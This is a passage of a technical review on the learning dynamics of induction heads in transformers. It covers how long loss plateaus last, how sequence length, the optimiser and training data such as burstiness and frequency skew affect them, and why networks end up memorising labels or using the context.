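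The quantity I is positive even when all states are equally common, so this push also exists in the chains of Edelman and colleagues. That may help explain why their networks could learn the induction head without first learning to count. It can't be the full explanation, because the simplified network starts with a working readout, which a real transformer has to learn.

With w_B and w_C at one third, the two parameters initially change at these rates:

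rate for β ≈ I H_S/(3S)

rate for β₁ ≈ F₁/(3S) + β I ln S/(3S)

The last term is the coupling, which makes β₁ grow faster once β has grown. If we treat the ten states as equally common, I is also 9/110. With sequences of 1,024 states, H_S is about 7.5, so matching initially grows about seven times as fast as previous-token attention. When both reach about 1, the softmaxes begin to respond strongly and the loss drops.

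Both pushes weaken as the sequence gets longer, which fits the very small but nonzero gradient that Varre and colleagues describe at the simpler counting strategies. Gibson and colleagues calculate the size of this gradient for a given sequence length.

### Removing one of the pushes

To test a prediction of the theory, Gibson and colleagues changed a single token in each generated sequence, replacing the second-to-last state with a newly drawn one. This removes the connection between that state and the one the network has to predict, and hardly affects the statistics of the rest of the sequence. It makes F₁ effectively zero, while the push towards matching remains.

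Matching should still grow in proportion to training time, t. The growth rate of previous-token attention now has only the coupling term, which is proportional to β and therefore to t, so previous-token attention should grow as t². In the original data, where the direct push dominates early on, it should grow as t.

The simplified network behaved as predicted. Matching grew as t with both kinds of data, while previous-token attention grew as t with the original data and as t² with the altered data. This is stronger evidence for the theory than a curve that fits it, because altering the data changed how one parameter grew in the expected way without changing how the other grew.

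The network still made the transition to the induction head without the direct push, so the push is not essential. The labelling tasks have no such push, because their pairs come in random order and the item before a label doesn't indicate which label the network will have to predict. In the equations of Muşat and colleagues, once the readout is in place, matching grows roughly as t and previous-token attention as t², the same pattern as in the altered Markov chains.

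Gibson and colleagues conclude that the network leaves the plateau by drifting slowly in a consistent direction, without needing a rare random fluctuation. The drop in loss looks sudden because the loss landscape becomes steep at the end of that drift.

### How sequence length affects the delay

The matching parameter changes faster than the other, so it largely determines how long the drift takes. Its initial rate is proportional to H_S/S, which gives a delay proportional to S/log S. Increasing the number of states from 128 to 1,024 should therefore make the delay about 5.6 times as long.

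This effect is much weaker than the quadratic growth Muşat and colleagues found. In their task, only one pair matches the query, however long the sequence is. In a ten-state Markov chain, the current state has occurred about S/10 times before. A longer sequence gives each occurrence a smaller share of the attention, but it also contains more occurrences.

The simplified network followed the S/log S rule, with or without the altered state. So did a two-layer transformer without the first layer's feedforward network, trained only on its prediction for the end of the sequence. Gibson and colleagues then restored more of the usual components, including learned embeddings and separate query, key and value matrices, and compared several ways of training:

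| Training method | How the delay depends on sequence length |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, loss at the last position only | Grows as S/log S |
| Stochastic gradient descent, loss at every position | Grows as S/(log S)² |
| AdamW, loss at every position | Roughly constant |
| AdamW with rotary embeddings | Does not follow the predicted rule |

When the loss covers every position, the network also learns from the short sequences that end at the early positions, where the push towards matching is stronger. With this loss, increasing the number of states from 128 to 1,024 makes the delay only about 3.9 times as long.

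The optimiser AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If a longer sequence shrinks all the gradients for matching by the same factor, that factor cancels out. But the delay still depended on sequence length when the loss covered only the last position. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise in batches of 64 sequences.

The theory also assumes that the network learns a separate number for each distance between tokens and adds it to the attention score, so a single number controls attention to the previous token. Rotary embeddings instead encode position by rotating the query and key vectors, so the same entries carry both position and content, and the network can't adjust one without affecting the other. Language models commonly use both AdamW and rotary embeddings, so the S/log S rule is unlikely to predict when they form induction heads.

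The size of the initial weights also matters. In the less simplified network, the matching strength is a product of several learned matrices, so it grows faster when those matrices start larger. With large initial weights, matching grew so quickly that the coupling term was no longer negligible, and previous-token attention had a t² component even with the original data. With small initial weights, neither parameter followed a simple power of t. In that case, the matrices that make up the matching strength have to grow together, like the two numbers in the product ab.

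## How long does the plateau last, and why does it vary between runs?

The simplest formula for the length of the plateau comes from Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer network, in which each token contains both an item and its label. The plateau's length depends mainly on the length of the input and the starting values of the matching strength β and the output weight w.

### Two equations for the wait

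In the full one-layer transformer, a feedforward network receives both the query and what the attention head retrieves, which makes memorising hard to separate from using the context. Nguyen and Reddy therefore built a simplified model that separates the two. The attention head produces one score from the examples, a feedforward network produces another from the query item alone, and the model adds them. It predicts the label +1 if the sum is positive and −1 otherwise.

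Near the start of training, gradient descent changes w and β at these rates:

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

N is the number of examples in the input, and c₁ and c₂ describe how much the feedforward network has memorised. c₁ is the average probability the network gives to the wrong label. It starts at about one half and falls towards 0 as the network memorises the training items. Since c₁ multiplies both rates, memorising slows the attention head's learning, because there is less loss left to remove. c₂ is the average probability of the right label, weighted towards the items the network gets most wrong. It rises from about one half towards 1.

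The term −c₂w limits the growth of w. While the head attends evenly to everything, what it retrieves is mostly random, and a large w would turn that into confident wrong predictions.

Even so, w has a positive slope when both numbers are zero. In Reddy's task, the readout's first slope came from labels absent from the sequence. That source is practically missing here, because there are only two labels and 100 examples almost always include both. But the examples' labels are random, so one label usually outnumbers the other. Since the query is a copy of one of the examples, it is more likely to have the more common label, and always choosing that label would be right about 54% of the time. This small advantage makes w positive, which gives β a slope.

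### How long the network waits

Suppose the network can't memorise at all, so that c₁ stays at one half. If w starts at zero, the term −c₂w is small for most of the wait, and Nguyen and Reddy leave it out. Dividing the second equation by the first then gives dβ/dw = w, so

β = β₀ + w²/2

where β₀ is the matching strength at the start. The equation for w becomes

dw/dt = e^(β₀) e^(w²/2) / (2N)

and the time it takes w to grow without limit is

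t = 2N e^(−β₀) ∫₀^∞ e^(−w²/2) dw = N√(2π) e^(−β₀)

The integral is finite because w grows so fast at the end that the last part takes almost no time. (In the real network the softmax stops this runaway growth, but by then the head has found the right example.)

With 100 examples, the formula gives a wait of 251 time units for β₀ = 0, 306 for β₀ = −0.2, and 205 for β₀ = +0.2. Each time unit is a fixed number of training steps.

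Leaving out −c₂w makes these waits slightly too short. For β₀ = 0, solving both equations numerically gives about 274 units instead of 251. In that solution, β reaches only 0.35 after 160 units and 1.2 after 240, when the matching example still gets about 3% of the attention. The rest of the growth happens in the last 34 units.

### Why some runs take much longer

In the approximate formula, the waiting time is proportional to e^(−β₀). Random starting weights give each run a different β₀, and because the dependence is exponential, a symmetric spread of β₀ values produces a lopsided spread of waiting times.

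For example, suppose β₀ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. With 100 examples, the median waiting time is 251 units. About one run in 40 finishes more than 159 units sooner than that, in less than 92 units, and about one in 40 finishes more than 429 units later, after more than 680. A histogram of the waiting times therefore has a long tail of slow runs.

The wait also depends on the starting value of w. Starting w at 0.2 shortens the wait by about 14%. Starting it at −0.2 lengthens the wait by about 18%, because β falls until w becomes positive.

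The tail is even longer when β₀ is far below zero. Then w soon settles at e^β/c₂, where it stops growing until β increases, so w and β rise slowly together. The wait is now proportional to N e^(−2β₀), so lowering β₀ by one unit makes it 7.4 times as long instead of 2.7 times.

Nguyen and Reddy tested these predictions on the original one-layer transformer, which learns full weight matrices. They drew new item-label pairs at every training step, so there was nothing to memorise, and recorded when accuracy on new items passed 95%. They ran about 100 seeds for each context length. The median wait grew in proportion to N, as predicted, and the waiting times had a long tail at every length.

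They found the same linear growth and broadly the same tail in a two-layer transformer, using at least 29 seeds for each length. But one layer is enough for their task, so this result doesn't show how long an induction head takes to form when a task requires both layers.

The linear growth is good evidence for the formula. The long tail is weaker evidence for the role of β₀, because the random choice of training sequences could also spread out the waiting times. A more direct test would measure β₀ at the start of each run and check whether it predicts when that run jumps.

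Differences between seeds also make it risky to judge a sudden improvement from a single run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models of different sizes on inputs longer than those in training. Performance falls into a high and a low cluster, and the seed affects which one a model ends up in. As a result, performance jumps suddenly with model size for some seeds and improves smoothly for others. These jumps occur across model sizes, not during training, so their cause may be different.

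### Removing the majority label

The formula assumes that one label usually outnumbers the other. Nguyen and Reddy also worked out what happens when every sequence contains exactly N/2 examples of each label. The rates become

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − 1)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

Both are zero when w and β are zero, so the starting point is now a saddle point. If w and β both become positive, the network learns to match the query with the right example. If both become negative, it moves toward a worse solution, much like the reversed circuit in Reddy's task with only eight labels.

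Of the 99 examples other than the matching one, 49 have the right label and 50 have the wrong one. If the head gives no attention to the matching example and averages the other labels, a negative w therefore favours the right answer. But that average is 1/99 away from zero, so the magnitude of w has to be about 99 times as large for the same confidence.

To test this, they trained the one-layer transformer on balanced sequences, with about 20 seeds for each number of item-label pairs in the training set. They counted a run as successful if its final accuracy on new items exceeded 75%. Far fewer runs succeeded than with ordinary data. Even with 31,336 pairs, about three times the number at which ordinary runs switch from memorising to using the context, many runs never learned to use the context, and some got stuck at intermediate accuracy.

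Balancing the labels leaves the matching example just as useful. It only removes a hint that raises accuracy from 50% to about 54%, but that hint had been pushing every run in the right direction. Some of the failed runs may also have been moving that way but too slowly, since the numbers grow slowly near a saddle point and memorising lowers c₁ in the meantime.

### Longer sequences and repeated tokens

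Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied how long the plateau lasts in a more general setting. Attention is sparse when it concentrates on a few tokens, as it does in both steps of an induction head. Zucchet and colleagues argue that sparse attention is especially likely to appear suddenly, because a network that starts by attending evenly to all tokens gives the important ones very little weight.

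Their simplest task has a sequence of S random vectors, each with D entries. The correct output is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, so the network has to learn both the matrix and where to attend. The model gives each position an adjustable attention score, whatever the content there. If all weights start at zero, training comes down to two numbers: w, which measures how much of the matrix the model has learned, and a, the lead of the last position's score over the others. Near the start, they change at the rates

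dw/dt ≈ (1 + a)/(S√D)

da/dt ≈ w/(S√D)

These equations are like those for the product ab in the discussion of clamping, except that w has a slope from the start. The model starts learning the matrix before attention. The time to leave the plateau is roughly proportional to S√D, apart from a logarithm. In simulations it grew as S^0.99 D^0.49.

#### Repetition within a sequence

If the important vector appears B times in the sequence, uniform attention gives it B times as much weight. The plateau then becomes B times shorter, so including the vector twice has the same effect as halving the sequence length. Muşat and colleagues had similarly suggested that, for induction heads, burstiness might work by shortening the effective context length.

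#### Repetition across sequences

Zucchet and colleagues also replaced the important vector with one particular vector in a fraction p of the training sequences. The length of the plateau is then proportional to

S√D / √(p²D + (1 − p)²)

With 64 entries per vector, p = 0.05 shortens the plateau by only about 3%, but p = 0.2 shortens it by 44% and p = 0.5 by 75%. The model quickly learns what to do with the repeated vector, which makes attending to the last position useful. The better attention then helps it learn the rest of the matrix. The plateau becomes shorter even on test data without repetition. Later in training, however, the model learns more slowly than it would without the repeated vector.

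#### From the simple model to transformers

Zucchet and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer on a harder version of the task, in which the important vector could appear anywhere in the sequence and an extra entry marked it. The plateau again grew with sequence length S and shrank with repetition B, but this time its duration scaled as (S/B)^0.80.

The exponent depended on the optimiser and on whether the important vector stayed in the same place. In a transformer with one layer and one head, the plateau grew as S^1.07 with stochastic gradient descent, but only as S^0.57 with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Keeping the important vector in the same place throughout training, which let the network find it by position, reduced the exponent from 0.58 to about 0.3. Adding layers or heads hardly changed the exponent. Doubling the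 number of heads made the plateau about 12% longer, whereas extra heads seemed to speed up learning in Singh and colleagues' experiments. The learning rate here was the same for every network size, which may partly explain the difference.

Their last task is close to Reddy's. The transformer reads key-value pairs and then a query, and has to output the value paired with the query. Each key and each value is a separate token, and the pairings change with every sequence, so the network needs an induction head. Accuracy jumped once, and both steps of the circuit appeared together. The time until accuracy reached 5% grew as N^2.25, where N is the number of pairs, so doubling the number of pairs made this time almost five times as long. It also grew as the number of possible tokens to the power 0.79.

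They suggest that the exponent for N is so high because the network has to learn two sparse attention patterns that depend on each other. Some of the increase may also come from the learning rate, which they chose separately for each setting. Larger tasks needed smaller learning rates, which require more steps.

Repetition within a sequence made this network learn up to four times as fast, and repetition across sequences up to twice as fast. But too much repetition led to solutions that failed on test data without repetition. For example, when the query's pair appears several times, the network can choose the most common value without matching anything.

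### Why the predictions differ

Context length matters in other tasks as well. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes transformers that learn to predict cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that change according to local rules. Larger rows made the plateau longer. Showing more steps of each automaton shortened the plateau at first, because the extra steps helped to identify the rules, but lengthened it as the context grew. The number of rules or colours usually made no difference, unless the task became too hard to learn within the 10,000 training steps.

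A factor can raise the loss on a plateau without making the plateau longer. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), each group of training examples has several candidate answers, and a second input shows which one is right. The network first ignores the second input and spreads its probability evenly over the candidates, so more candidates mean a higher loss on the plateau. When the total number of training examples was fixed, the number of candidates had no effect on the plateau's length, but more training examples made it longer. This network has to memorise its examples, so the result doesn't directly apply to networks that retrieve labels from the context.

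In language models, context length has the opposite effect. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that induction heads form after fewer training steps when the context is longer.

The table shows how the wait, in training steps or the equivalent, depends on context length when everything else stays the same. N is the number of pairs, S is the number of tokens or states, and C is the context length of a language model.

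| Study | Task | Training | Wait grows as | Effect of doubling the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Reddy | Item and label in one token | Stochastic gradient descent | N | 2 times |
| Zucchet and colleagues, simple model | One important vector, fixed position | Gradient descent | S | 2 times |
| Zucchet and colleagues, transformer | One marked vector, random position | Adam | S^0.80 | 1.7 times |
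| Muşat and colleagues | Separate items and labels | Gradient descent | N² | 4 times |
| Zucchet and colleagues, paired tokens | Separate keys and values | Adam | N^2.25 | 4.8 times |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains, loss at the last position | Stochastic gradient descent | S/log S | 1.8 times (from 512 to 1,024) |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Ordinary text | Language-model training | C^−0.62 | 0.65 times |

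Among the small models, the format of the task makes the biggest difference to the plateau's length. When an item and its label share a token, the weak signal that the network must strengthen is the 1/N share of attention that the right example gets at the start of training. When they are separate tokens, the signal is the product of two such shares, one in each attention layer, so it shrinks as 1/N². Reddy's formula contains the same two shares, so its slope for matching also shrinks as 1/N² for long sequences. In a Markov chain, the extra occurrences of the current state offset much of this reduction.

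The optimiser matters because Adam, like AdamW, divides each gradient by its typical size, which can cancel the effect of a longer context. But the paired-token task has a steep exponent even with Adam. One possible reason is noise, which Gibson and colleagues also blame for the delay that remained in one of their AdamW experiments. The paired-token network trains on batches of 32 sequences and predicts only one token in each. If random variation between batches is much larger than the useful part of the gradient, Adam divides mostly by the size of the noise, so a weaker signal still slows learning.

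Positional encoding can change the result too. Finding a token by its position is easier for a network than recognising its content, as the lower exponent for a fixed position shows. The S/log S rule also does not hold with rotary embeddings.

Which predictions count towards the loss may help explain why a longer context has the opposite effect in language models. They learn from their prediction at every position, so a longer context gives them more predictions to learn from in each training step. In the tasks with item-label pairs, only the prediction for the final query counts, however long the context is, and the extra pairs only make the right label harder to find.

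## Which properties of the training data favour using the context?

Most of the waiting times above come from tasks where the pairings of items and labels change with every sequence, so the network can't memorise them. When items keep the same labels throughout training, memorising also works, and a network that memorises quickly enough may never form an induction head. In 2022, Chan and colleagues showed that the statistics of the training data largely determine whether a transformer learns to memorise the labels or use the context.

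### Experiments with handwritten characters

A 12-layer transformer read eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then had to label a ninth image, the query. Each class of character normally had its own label, fixed throughout training.

The training data mixed two kinds of sequence. In bursty sequences, three of the eight examples belonged to the query's class. Three others belonged to a second class, so the network couldn't find the answer by picking the most common label. In the remaining sequences the classes were random. The query's class was usually missing from the examples, and the network then had to recall the label from memory.

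Each sequence in the test of in-context learning contained four examples of each of two new classes. Chance accuracy in the memory test was usually 1 in 1,600.

They changed five properties of the training data:

| Property | Example | What they varied |
|---|---|---|
| Burstiness | Three of the eight examples are owls, and so is the query | The share of bursty sequences |
| Number of classes | Hundreds of kinds of animal instead of a few | From 100 to 12,800 classes |
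| Variation within a class | No two owls look the same | One image per class, one image with added noise, or 20 drawings |
| Changing labels | Owls are BLUE in one sequence and RED in the next | The number of possible labels per class |
| Skewed frequencies | One item in 10 is an owl and one in 128,000 is an axolotl | The exponent α |

The network did better on new classes and worse on the memory test when more of the sequences were bursty. Aoyama and colleagues point out that burstiness in this sense combines how often an item recurs in a sequence with how reliably the same label follows it.

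Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, with 90% of the sequences bursty, had the same two effects. One reason is that each class then appears less often. But even after the same number of appearances per class, the network with 1,600 classes had memorised much less, so the amount the network has to store also matters. The network used the context only when the data had both burstiness and a large number of classes.

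Omniglot has only 1,623 classes, so Chan and colleagues rotated and flipped the images to make 12,800. Accuracy on new classes rose further. However, some characters look the same after a rotation or flip, so the same image could appear with several labels, which also favours using the context.

A separate experiment varied the number of labels each class could have. A class kept one label within a sequence but could have a different one in the next, and the more labels each class had, the more the network used the context. If owls are labelled BLUE in half of the sequences and RED in the other half, a network that ignores the context can't get its average loss on owls below ln 2, or about 0.69, however long it trains. Adding more classes makes memorising slower but doesn't impose such a limit.

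Networks tended to use the context more, and memorise less, when the images in a class varied more. This surprised Chan and colleagues, because such variation makes the task harder. The effect has a limit, since very different drawings of the same character are also hard to match with each other.

The architecture also matters. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time without attention, on data with 1,600 classes. Across 60 runs with a range of learning rates, none of these networks did better than chance on new classes, while transformers trained on the same data did.

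### The same effects in a two-layer network

Reddy reproduced these effects in the two-layer network trained on random vectors. Starting from 1,024 equally common classes with B = 1 and ε = 0.1, Reddy changed one property at a time. Increasing the number of classes, the burstiness or the variation within classes each improved accuracy on new classes and reduced accuracy on the memory test.

In the character task, each additional class normally brings an additional label, and Singh and colleagues found that more labels slow down copying. Reddy's task has 32 labels regardless of the number of classes, so the effect of adding classes can't come from the number of labels.

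When Reddy drew all the classes in each sequence at random, so that the context rarely helped, the network memorised the labels perfectly. A lack of capacity therefore can't be the reason when it fails to memorise them on sequences that contain a matching example.

### Why learning one solution slows the other

Reddy suggests that the network learns two solutions, memorising and an induction head, independently and at different rates until almost no loss is left. More classes and more variation slow memorising, while more burstiness makes the induction head form faster. Whichever solution removes most of the loss first leaves little for the other to improve.

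Once the network can label a sequence from memory, the cross-entropy loss gives it little gradient for learning to use the context. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is the probability the network gives that label, minus 1. When the network guesses evenly among 32 labels, the slope is −0.97. Once a memorised association gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the slope is only −0.01. The attention layers receive their gradients through these scores, so their gradients also shrink roughly a hundredfold on that sequence. Once the induction head works, the gradients for memorising shrink in the same way.

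Some properties slow both matching and memorising, and the balance then depends on which they slow more. Variation within classes, for example, lowers the average dot product of two items from the same class to 0.5 at ε = 1, but the matching item still stands out among eight. To memorise the labels, the classifier has to learn to distinguish all 1,024 classes using items that never repeat exactly. More classes also slow matching, as Singh and colleagues found in their clamping experiments, but in Reddy's network they evidently slow memorising more.

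For burstiness, we can extend Reddy's formula, which assumes B = 1. If every class in the sequence appears B times and has a different label from the others, the slope that starts the whole process becomes

slope for ξ at the start = (L − N/B)/L × B/(2N + 1)

With 32 labels and eight pairs, the slope is 0.044 for B = 1, 0.103 for B = 2 and 0.221 for B = 4. Doubling B more than doubles the slope, because the correct label gets twice as much attention and there are fewer other labels in the sequence.

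*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* proves a similar result for the whole circuit. When a sequence is long and the relevant pair appears B times, the gradient for the induction head is about B times as large.

The same paper calculates how much memorising holds the circuit back. In its task, most tokens have a usual partner that the network can memorise. A share f_r of the tokens are rare ones that the network never sees twice, and a share f_v of the common ones have a different partner from usual. Once the network has memorised the usual partners, the gradient for the induction head shrinks to this fraction of its original size:

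f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

This fraction is the share of the data on which memory fails. If 10% of the tokens are rare and 5% of the common ones have an unusual partner, the fraction is 0.145, so the circuit initially develops about seven times more slowly. Without rare tokens or unusual partners, the gradient disappears. In the paper's experiments, the model also memorises first and forms the induction head later.

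Reddy offers the difference in rates as a possible explanation, but changing the data tests it only indirectly. Gibson and colleagues provided more direct evidence by slowing the circuit itself in their Markov-chain networks. Nguyen and Reddy later developed the idea into a quantitative theory.

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Bryan Chan et al., 2024) explains the choice between memory and context by accuracy instead of speed. Its simplified model contains one predictor that uses memory and one that uses the context. For each input, the model relies on whichever predictor would make the smaller error on new data.

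Memory improves with practice. After a class has appeared n times, the loss from relying on memory exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most about

(L − 1) ln n / (2n)

where L is again the number of labels. The other predictor averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. There is a limit on how sharply it can match, so examples with the wrong label always add some error.

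With ten labels, eight examples and the limit on matching from Chan, Chen and colleagues' illustration, using the context gives a loss of at least 0.49 if one example has the right label and at least 0.13 if four do. According to the formula, memory reaches these losses after a class has appeared roughly 30 and 185 times, respectively. Burstiness therefore makes the context the better choice for more classes, including some fairly common ones.

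### Why a frequency exponent near 1 supports both

When all classes were equally common, none of the networks in the character experiments did well on both tests. Chan and colleagues then used 12,800 classes and made some much more common than others, with each class's frequency proportional to 1/r^α, where r is its rank.

At α = 0, the networks used the context and did not memorise. As α increased, they became worse at using the context and better at remembering the ten most common classes. At α = 1, they did well on both. They did not memorise the other classes at any value of α. Reddy's small network behaved similarly. It could also do both at α = 1, but it memorised only the more common classes.

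The formula for the frequencies helps to explain this. The table shows what share of the data each group of classes makes up when there are 12,800 classes:

| α | Ten most common classes | Classes ranked 11 to 100 | The other 12,700 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 6% | 92% |
| 1 | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.004% |

At α = 1, the common classes appear often enough for the network to memorise them early. But about half of the data comes from classes outside the top 100, and the loss on these stays high until the induction head forms. The induction head works for every class, so once it forms, little loss remains, memorising almost stops, and the network never memorises the rare classes.

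When α is well above 1, memorising a few classes removes nearly all of the loss. The network still handles the rare classes poorly, but they appear too seldom to affect training much. If it has memorised the 100 most common classes and treats the rest as rare tokens, the formula above implies that the gradient for the induction head shrinks to 48% of its original size at α = 1, 7% at α = 1.5 and 0.004% at α = 3. At α = 3, the network memorises even the ten most common classes less well, because the top three make up 97% of the data.

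When α is well below 1, no class is common enough for the network to memorise it early, so the result depends on the number of classes. The induction head forms first if there are many classes, and the network then gains little from memorising them. If there are few, the network can memorise them all before the induction head forms.

There is also a mathematical reason for the change around α = 1. If α is greater than 1, the sum of 1/r^α approaches a fixed limit as the number of classes grows, so the most common classes keep a substantial share of the data. If α is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit, and the share of the top 100 classes shrinks towards zero. Nguyen and Reddy note that rare pairs the network hasn't memorised then dominate the loss.

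With a finite number of classes the change is gradual, and Chan and colleagues caution that the best exponent may differ in other training setups. The match with word frequencies in natural languages may be a coincidence.

A network can also have both abilities and still use the wrong one. When Chan and colleagues considered all the labels as possible answers, instead of only the two in the sequence, the networks trained at α = 1 were still clearly above chance but less accurate than some other networks. They often answered with a label that wasn't in the sequence, even though they usually gave the correct label a higher score than the other label in the sequence.

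### When some sequences have no matching example

When Reddy guaranteed a matching example in only some of the training sequences, the network always ended up memorising.

Reddy's explanation is that the context alone can no longer bring the loss to zero. Suppose 10% of the sequences have no match. A network with a perfect induction head and no memorised labels can only guess on these, so its loss is about 3.47 on each of them, or 0.35 averaged over all sequences. Memorising the labels can remove this loss, and it also works on the other 90%.

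This explains why the network has to memorise, but not why it doesn't also have an induction head. Reddy mentions the result without showing the training runs, so it is hard to tell whether the induction head never formed or formed and then disappeared.

The result also seems to conflict with the character experiments, where networks used the context even though 10% of the sequences usually had no match. The results may differ because the networks were at different stages of training. With many equally common classes, the networks of Chan and colleagues had memorised very little after 500,000 steps, so they were still far from zero loss. Some of their networks also used the context less as training went on, as we would expect if memorising eventually replaces using the context.

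The network learns both to memorise labels and to use the context when some of the training sequences contain new classes with random labels. It can label these new classes only from the context, but it still needs memory for familiar classes that have no match there, so it must learn both solutions to bring the loss to zero. Reddy trained the network on several such mixtures, with 256 familiar classes, and it learned both every time. This shows that even a two-layer network can contain both solutions at once, and that when it learns only one, the cause is training data that favour the other too weakly.

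### Two attention parameters are enough

Reddy also repeated the main experiments with the reduced model, whose attention layers can adjust only the strengths of previous-token attention and matching. With 512 classes as the starting point, this model responded in the same way as the full network to the number of classes, burstiness, variation within classes and skewed frequencies.

This rules out several explanations for the effects, at least in the reduced model. The copying and routing between layers are built in, so the data can't change how quickly the model learns them. The model also can't learn a general preference for labels over items. It has only an induction head that becomes stronger and a classifier that can memorise, both trained on the same loss.

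In this model, the classifier both memorises labels and turns the retrieved label into a prediction. More classes or more variation could therefore affect the induction head through either function. The simplified one-layer model of Nguyen and Reddy avoids this problem by keeping memory and attention separate. It also switches from memorising to using the context when the number of item-label pairs is large enough, so the two solutions can compete without sharing a classifier.

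## Why do some runs memorise instead, and can the ability be lost?

In the one-layer network of Nguyen and Reddy, whether the network memorises or learns to use the context depends mainly on K, the number of item-label pairs in the training data. The network memorises the labels and never learns to use the context when K is far below 10,000, and it learns to use the context without memorising when K is far above that. The switch happens within a narrow range of K around a value called the task diversity threshold, K*.

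### Limited capacity or a race

The obvious explanation is that a network learns to use the context only when it can't store all the training pairs in its weights. Memorising every pair brings the training loss to zero, so a network that can do this doesn't need the context. When there are more pairs than the weights can store, some loss remains, which the network can remove only by using the context.

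The other explanation, suggested by Reddy, is a race between the two solutions. Increasing the number of pairs, K, slows memorisation but hardly affects how quickly the attention head forms, so above some value of K the attention head forms first. Under this explanation, the network could still have memorised all the pairs given more time.

Nguyen and Reddy derived a criterion that covers both cases. In their equations, the attention head learns at a rate proportional to c₁, the average probability of the wrong label from memory, which falls from one half as the network memorises. The attention head therefore runs on a clock that slows down:

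I_K(t) = 2 ∫₀ᵗ c₁(t′) dt′

If the network memorises nothing, c₁ stays at one half and the clock shows ordinary training time. The head finds the in-context solution when the clock reaches t_ICL = N√(2π) e^(−β₀), the waiting time derived earlier for a network that can't memorise. The network therefore learns to use the context if

t_ICL < I_K(∞)

The right-hand side is the clock's final reading, which measures how long memorising takes. If the network lacks the capacity to memorise everything, c₁ never falls to zero, so the clock never stops and the network always learns to use the context eventually. If the final reading is finite, the result depends on whether the network learns to use the context before it finishes memorising.

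To find out which case applied, Nguyen and Reddy trained the memorising part alone, on between 500 and 50,000 pairs. The final reading was finite throughout this range, which extends to about five times the threshold, so capacity can't explain the threshold in this network. They could measure memorising separately because the attention head has almost no effect on the loss before the jump and so doesn't slow memorising.

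The final reading grew as K^0.7, so doubling the number of pairs makes memorising take about 62% longer. Setting it equal to the attention head's waiting time gives

K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) e^(−β₀/0.7)

The exponent for N is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so doubling the number of examples in each sequence should make the threshold about 2.7 times as high. When Nguyen and Reddy trained the original one-layer transformer with different values of N and K, they measured an exponent of 1.41. The close match strongly supports the race explanation, because the 0.7 came from experiments without any attention. However, they have no theory for the 0.7, and it may be different for other networks.

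### Why runs near the threshold split into two groups

The threshold K* also depends on β₀, the random starting value of the matching strength. Compared with a run that starts at zero, a run that starts at −0.2 has a threshold 33% higher, and one that starts at +0.2 has a threshold 25% lower. As a result, about 10,000 pairs is above the threshold for some runs and below it for others.

Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 runs near the threshold and found that few succeeded very late. With 9,666 pairs, runs either jumped fairly early or still hadn't jumped when training ended after about 450,000 iterations.

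The slowing clock explains the gap. Suppose there are 100 examples per sequence, c₁ falls exponentially, and the clock stops at 251, exactly what a run with β₀ = 0 needs:

| β₀ | Clock reading needed | Training time until the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 152 | 234 |
| 0.2 | 205 | 428 |
| 0.1 | 227 | 590 |
| 0.01 | 248 | 1,156 |
| −0.1 | 277 | never |

Only runs with β₀ between 0 and 0.1 jump after time 590. If β₀ varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 8% of runs fall in that range, and half of all runs never jump.

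### Two thresholds for Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues found evidence for both explanations in a single network. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict sequences from a fixed set of K Markov chains. The network could memorise the chains, recognise which one a sequence came from, and use the stored probabilities. Alternatively, it could form an induction head and estimate the probabilities from the sequence, which also works for new chains.

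The lower threshold was at about 94 chains. Below it, the network went from counting single states to memorising, while above it the network formed an induction head. The 64 runs with 94 chains again split into two groups, those that formed an induction head early and those that hadn't formed one after 50,000 iterations.

To test whether speed sets this threshold, Gibson and colleagues changed how fast each of the two competing solutions formed. When they scaled down the gradients for previous-token attention, the induction head formed more slowly and the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the second feedforward network the identity of the chain, memorising became faster and the threshold rose about tenfold.

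Changing the gradients is the cleaner test because it does not change the network's architecture, and therefore what the network can store. If capacity were the whole explanation, changing the gradients would have no effect. Supplying the chain's identity also removes part of what a memorising network has to compute, so it could raise capacity as well as speed.

They also suggest why a small lead can determine which circuit the network ends up using. If the network's prediction is a weighted average of two circuits' predictions, training shifts the weight towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. Each circuit's gradient is also proportional to its weight, so the leading circuit learns faster and the other more slowly, even if the other would be better in the end.

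Between the lower threshold and the upper one, at about 7,000 chains, the network first formed an induction head and later memorised the chains. Memorising can still lower the loss after the induction head has formed, because the stored probabilities are exact, while an induction head has to estimate them from a limited number of observations. The delay before memorising increased steeply with the number of chains. Gibson and colleagues fitted a curve in which the delay grows as 1/(K₂* − K)², where K is the number of chains, and becomes infinite at the upper threshold, K₂*. Their estimate of the share of chains the network would eventually memorise reached zero earlier, at about 5,000 chains.

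They attribute the upper threshold to capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, one feedforward network encodes pairs of neighbouring states, the circuit averages the encodings into a vector that identifies the chain, and a second feedforward network turns this vector into predictions. Adding a layer to the first network hardly changed how many chains the circuit could usefully memorise. Removing a layer from the second reduced that number about tenfold, and lengthening the vector increased it roughly exponentially, up to a limit. Retrieving the right probabilities for a chain is apparently harder for the circuit than recognising the chain.

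| Number of chains | What the network does | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
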